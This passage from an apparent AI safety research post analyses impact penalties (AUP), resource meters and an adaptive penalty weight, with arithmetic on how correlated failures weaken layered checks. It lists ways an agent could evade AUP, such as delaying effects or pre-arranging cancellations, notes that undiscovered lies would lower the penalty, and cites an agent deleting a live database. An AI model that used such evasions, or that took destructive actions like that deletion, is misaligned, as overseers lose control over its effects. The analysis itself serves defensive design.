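Some of the overlap that these remedies treat as an error may be worth accepting, because two flawed measures can catch more than one if they fail in different places. In an earlier version of its guidelines, EPA (2017) described a trade-off between "inclusion and redundancy". Adding a method may bring in effects that the others leave out, but it may also count some effects again. An analyst who needs an accurate total has reason to worry equally about both errors, but the designer of an agent would usually rather penalize posters twice than leave out a catastrophe.

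Overman and Bayati built this idea into their extension of AUP, which adds up how far an action moves several imperfect evaluators' scores from those for a cautious baseline action. The evaluators don't have to agree on what is good, as long as a risky action changes some of their scores. Any function that produces a number can serve as an evaluator, so a resource meter could be one of them. After each action, the system updates λ according to the harm it has observed:

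new λ = λ + η(loss − α)

Here α is the rate of harm that the designer will tolerate and η sets the size of the adjustment. A harmful action raises λ, and a harmless one lowers it.

This would correct the harmless kind of double counting, because λ would gradually fall if counting a resource twice made the agent too cautious. It wouldn't correct the balance between money and other harm, because the same λ multiplies all the scores. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of observed harm still stays within the target, but an agent with badly balanced scores might have to fall back on the baseline action more often to meet it. An undiscovered lie would also count as harmless and lower λ.

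AUP and a resource meter do miss different things in several of the earlier examples. AUP registers the unused credit line, which a consumption meter misses. A meter that covers subagents registers the purchases by Armstrong's subagent, which the revised AUP misses. TurnTrout lists other ways to get around AUP, such as delaying an effect until after the penalty period or arranging in advance for something to cancel a later penalty. He expected the need for resources to limit these schemes somewhat, and a resource penalty would discourage them further.

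The benefit depends on how often the two measures fail together. Suppose the impact measure overlooks a fraction p of harmful plans, the meter overlooks a fraction q, and r is the correlation between the two kinds of failure. The fraction that both overlook is

pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

If the impact measure overlooks 10% of harmful plans and the meter overlooks 60%, the results are:

| Correlation between failures | Harmful plans that both overlook |
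|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0% |
| 0.1 | 7.5% |
| 0.2 | 8.9% |
| 0.27 | 10% |

If the two measures fail independently, even this poor resource meter catches 40% of the harmful plans that the impact measure misses. If their failures have a correlation of only 0.27, it catches none of them, because every harmful plan that the impact measure misses also uses few resources.

The measures are likely to miss some of the same harms. Persuasion and released information use few resources, and their effects are also hard to forecast. When the PocketOS agent deleted the live database, its resource use and its forecast of the damage would both have been low. If nearly every auxiliary goal depends on energy, the AUP score is also close to a second energy meter and will tend to miss whatever the first one misses.

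The benefit shrinks further when an agent searches through many plans, because a capable agent may need only one that gets past both measures. Suppose a job has 20 harmful plans, and failures on one plan are independent of failures on the others. The chance that at least one plan gets past the impact measure is 88%, and the chance that at least one gets past both measures is still 71%.

A second measure, even a crude one, is more useful if it covers something the first is likely to miss. At PocketOS, another resource total would have added little, but a count of the stored data a command would erase, taken from the storage system rather than the agent's forecast, would have been very large.
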